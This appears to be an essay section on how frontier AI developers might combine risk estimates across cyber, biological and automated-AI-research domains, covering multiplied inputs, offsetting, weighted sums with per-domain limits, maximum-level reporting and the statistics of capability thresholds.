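Murray and colleagues describe how to estimate the inputs. Experts first estimate the risk without AI. They then imagine a model that can complete a particular test task but nothing harder, and estimate how much it would change each input. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty links test results to risk. A computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of possible damage instead of a single figure.

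Murray and colleagues also checked whether an expert reviewer would notice false probabilities. They falsified three of 12, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in cybersecurity, the domain with the best data. They designed the method for all four risks in the EU Code of Practice, but don't claim it works for gradual effects such as labour market disruption.

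Multiplying the inputs compounds their errors. If N, P and h are each uncertain by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 6.7. If all three errors go in the same direction, the factor can reach 27. Simply adding the damage from different pathways can count some of it twice, because a password stolen in one attack may be the first step in another.

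Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these limits. Their inputs are mostly their own illustrative assumptions, and the estimate they use for worldwide cybercrime damage has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Like Koessler and colleagues, they want such calculations to help set capability thresholds, not to decide releases. That seems right as long as the uncertainty is often larger than the difference between an acceptable and an unacceptable model.

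### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological misuse but don't calculate a result. Cyber analysts can check their estimates against breach reports and simulated networks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that analysts can't observe the number of attempts, the success rate or the typical harm. Experts can still estimate these quantities, but they have no record of past attacks to check their estimates against.

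Tests of AI models don't fill the gap. Models do very well on some tests of biological knowledge, but the evidence that they help someone complete the whole process is weaker and less consistent. According to Anterola and colleagues, no single test covers the whole process, is accepted across the field, and is still hard enough to separate the best models.

Leaving biology blank is more honest than inventing a number, but anyone who then adds up the domains is counting biology's risk as zero. For Astra and Sol, both rated High in biology, a total based only on cyber harm would be too low by an unknown amount.

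The two domains don't share a unit either. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid a disputed conversion. They connect the two through a California law that covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Treating those limits as equivalent would value a death at about $20 million, but listing both in a law doesn't imply that they are equally bad.

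### Measuring AI research by its speed

Automated AI research has no particular victim, method of attack or historical precedent. It could make every other danger arrive sooner, so it acts more like a multiplier on the other domains than an additional hazard. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure how fast AI is improving, and set their threshold at progress of five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

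The figure is consistent with two companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold is roughly double the normal rate of progress for a year, which produces about 12 extra months of progress. OpenAI's is five times the normal rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also produces 12 extra months, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12.

The threshold is applied to an index that combines many AI benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 161, and the company's best model 134 days earlier scored 145. That is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 in an earlier period. This speedup didn't cross the threshold.

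A composite makes sense as a trigger here because the danger is faster progress overall, not a high score in one area. But the measure is backward-looking, since a model can't speed up the research that produced it. A company could also double its rate of progress for three years, gaining 36 extra months of progress, without ever reaching five times the trend. Anterola and colleagues intend the threshold as a minimum that all companies could accept, and a company that wants an early warning would need a lower one.

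For Astra, the method would give a rough dollar figure for cyber, no result for biology and a speed for AI research. None of the rules can combine those into one meaningful score.

### Letting one risk offset another

Even with a common unit, someone has to decide whether a low risk in one domain can make up for a high risk in another. American regulators once set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, the three main dangers of a rocket launch. Koessler and colleagues report that each limit was 30 in a million, and that a single combined limit of 100 in a million later replaced them. A launch with risks of 80, 5 and 5 in a million would have failed the old rule because 80 exceeds 30, but it passes the new one because the total is 90.

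That change is defensible because the dangers come from the same event, regulators have a common measure for them, and the combined limit almost equals the sum of the old ones. The change also lets engineers spend money where it reduces the total most.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a similar budget for AI systems, with shares for the data, the hardware and the model. They write that each component should stay within an acceptable limit, but their formula only requires the total risk to stay within the total budget. With a budget of 3 for each component, or 9 in total, risks of 7, 1 and 1 would pass, although the first is more than twice its share. A rule meant to limit both the total and each component has to include both limits.

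Offsetting is much harder to justify for Astra. A developer who reduced cyber risk would have to know that the reduction outweighed a biological risk nobody has managed to estimate. The people who benefit from fewer cyberattacks may also be different from those who would die in an epidemic. Until the estimates improve, offsetting is easier to justify within a domain, such as between two kinds of fraud, than across domains.

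### Weighted sums within limits

A good practical argument for weighted sums is that safeguards can conflict. Keeping longer records of conversations may help a company catch hackers but expose more private information if the records leak. When no design minimises every risk, published weights at least make the trade-off visible. The weights can also vary with the use, so a hospital can give reliability more weight than a games company does.

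A rule can have these advantages and still keep the vetoes. Suppose a company scores three designs for cyber risk and privacy risk, using a common unit of harm, and rejects any design that scores above 50 on either.

| Design | Cyber risk | Privacy risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If the company compares only the sums, it chooses C, which exceeds the cyber limit. If it first removes any design over a limit and then compares the sums, it chooses A. The weights then affect only the choice among acceptable designs.

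### Reporting the highest level found anywhere

Wisakanto and colleagues favour using the maximum in a final report. Assessors place each accident or attack they can imagine on a table with six levels of severity and nine of likelihood, which gives it a risk level from 0 to 9. The report shows the highest level for each group of abilities and the highest overall, so that averaging doesn't dilute the worst findings. If assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the report keeps the highest estimate.

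This approach is cautious, and the separate results show which group produced the highest level. But that level depends partly on how thoroughly the assessors looked. A team that examines 100 scenarios is more likely to find a serious danger than one that examines ten, and also more likely to overrate at least one scenario. The highest levels of two models are therefore comparable only if the assessments were equally thorough.

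The maximum also depends on how assessors divide the scenarios. If an attack has a 1 in 200 chance, splitting it into ten variants with a 1 in 2,000 chance each can put every variant in a lower likelihood band. The reported level may then fall even though the total danger is the same. Assessors can prevent this by adding the probabilities of closely related scenarios before they use the table.

### Refusing to combine the harms

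Another position is that developers shouldn't combine harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to people's rights at all. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) cautions that people in different roles need different overall scores, and that the caveats tend to disappear as a score reaches a wider audience. A hospital buying an AI system and a national security agency, for example, are unlikely to want the same weights.

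The objection is persuasive against a single score but weaker against a single decision, because the developer still has to release the model or hold it back. Giving each harm its own veto still allows that decision, but it requires a limit for each harm, and setting those limits also takes judgement. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which, even for deaths alone, the acceptable annual chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

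### When the evaluation is uncertain

When a developer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it can work out each decision using both the lowest and the highest plausible rating. If Astra's biology rating could be either High or Critical, the required security would be the same, because its cyber rating is already Critical. The biology safeguards would change, so they are the reason to run more biology tests.

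Vaguely worded thresholds add uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. A reviewer can test a threshold's wording by giving two teams the same results and comparing their ratings.

Small samples can mislead even when the wording is clear. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger cyber safeguards once a model can complete a full simulated network attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, meaning that the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. This is meant to prevent one lucky run from triggering the safeguards, but the type of interval they chose has a lower end above zero after any success, so one lucky run is still enough. With two successes in ten trials, the interval runs from about 3%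 to 56%. Requiring a lower end above 5% would mean at least three successes in ten.

For a safety threshold, missing a real ability is probably the more serious error. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten trials in 35% of evaluations. With 30 trials, that falls to 4%.

### Pressure to redefine the domain that sets the level

When the highest domain level sets the overall level, all the pressure to weaken a definition falls on that domain. Weakening the cyber definition could lower Sol's highest level, but weakening the biology definition would not. Separate triggers spread this pressure across domains because each definition then has its own consequences for the company.

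Some changes are justified, because a threshold that nearly every model crosses is no use as an alarm. In April 2026, Anthropic said that "many models already" provided the kind of help described in its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if the threshold was read literally. The company said this wording didn't match the risk it was concerned about and would probably change. But companies write their own definitions and benefit from loosening them, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

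Setting limits in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable, but Koessler and colleagues warn that it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest using outside assessors and having different people estimate different steps of an attack, which makes it harder for any one of them to bias the overall estimate.

When a company changes a definition, it should rate the same models under the old and new wording and publish both results. If Sol were Critical under the old wording and High under the new, readers would know that the model hadn't become safer.

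Publishing both ratings doesn't help if the policy has no threshold for the domain. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on the same simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI rated the model High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. A minimum threshold that applied to both companies would have triggered safeguards for both models.
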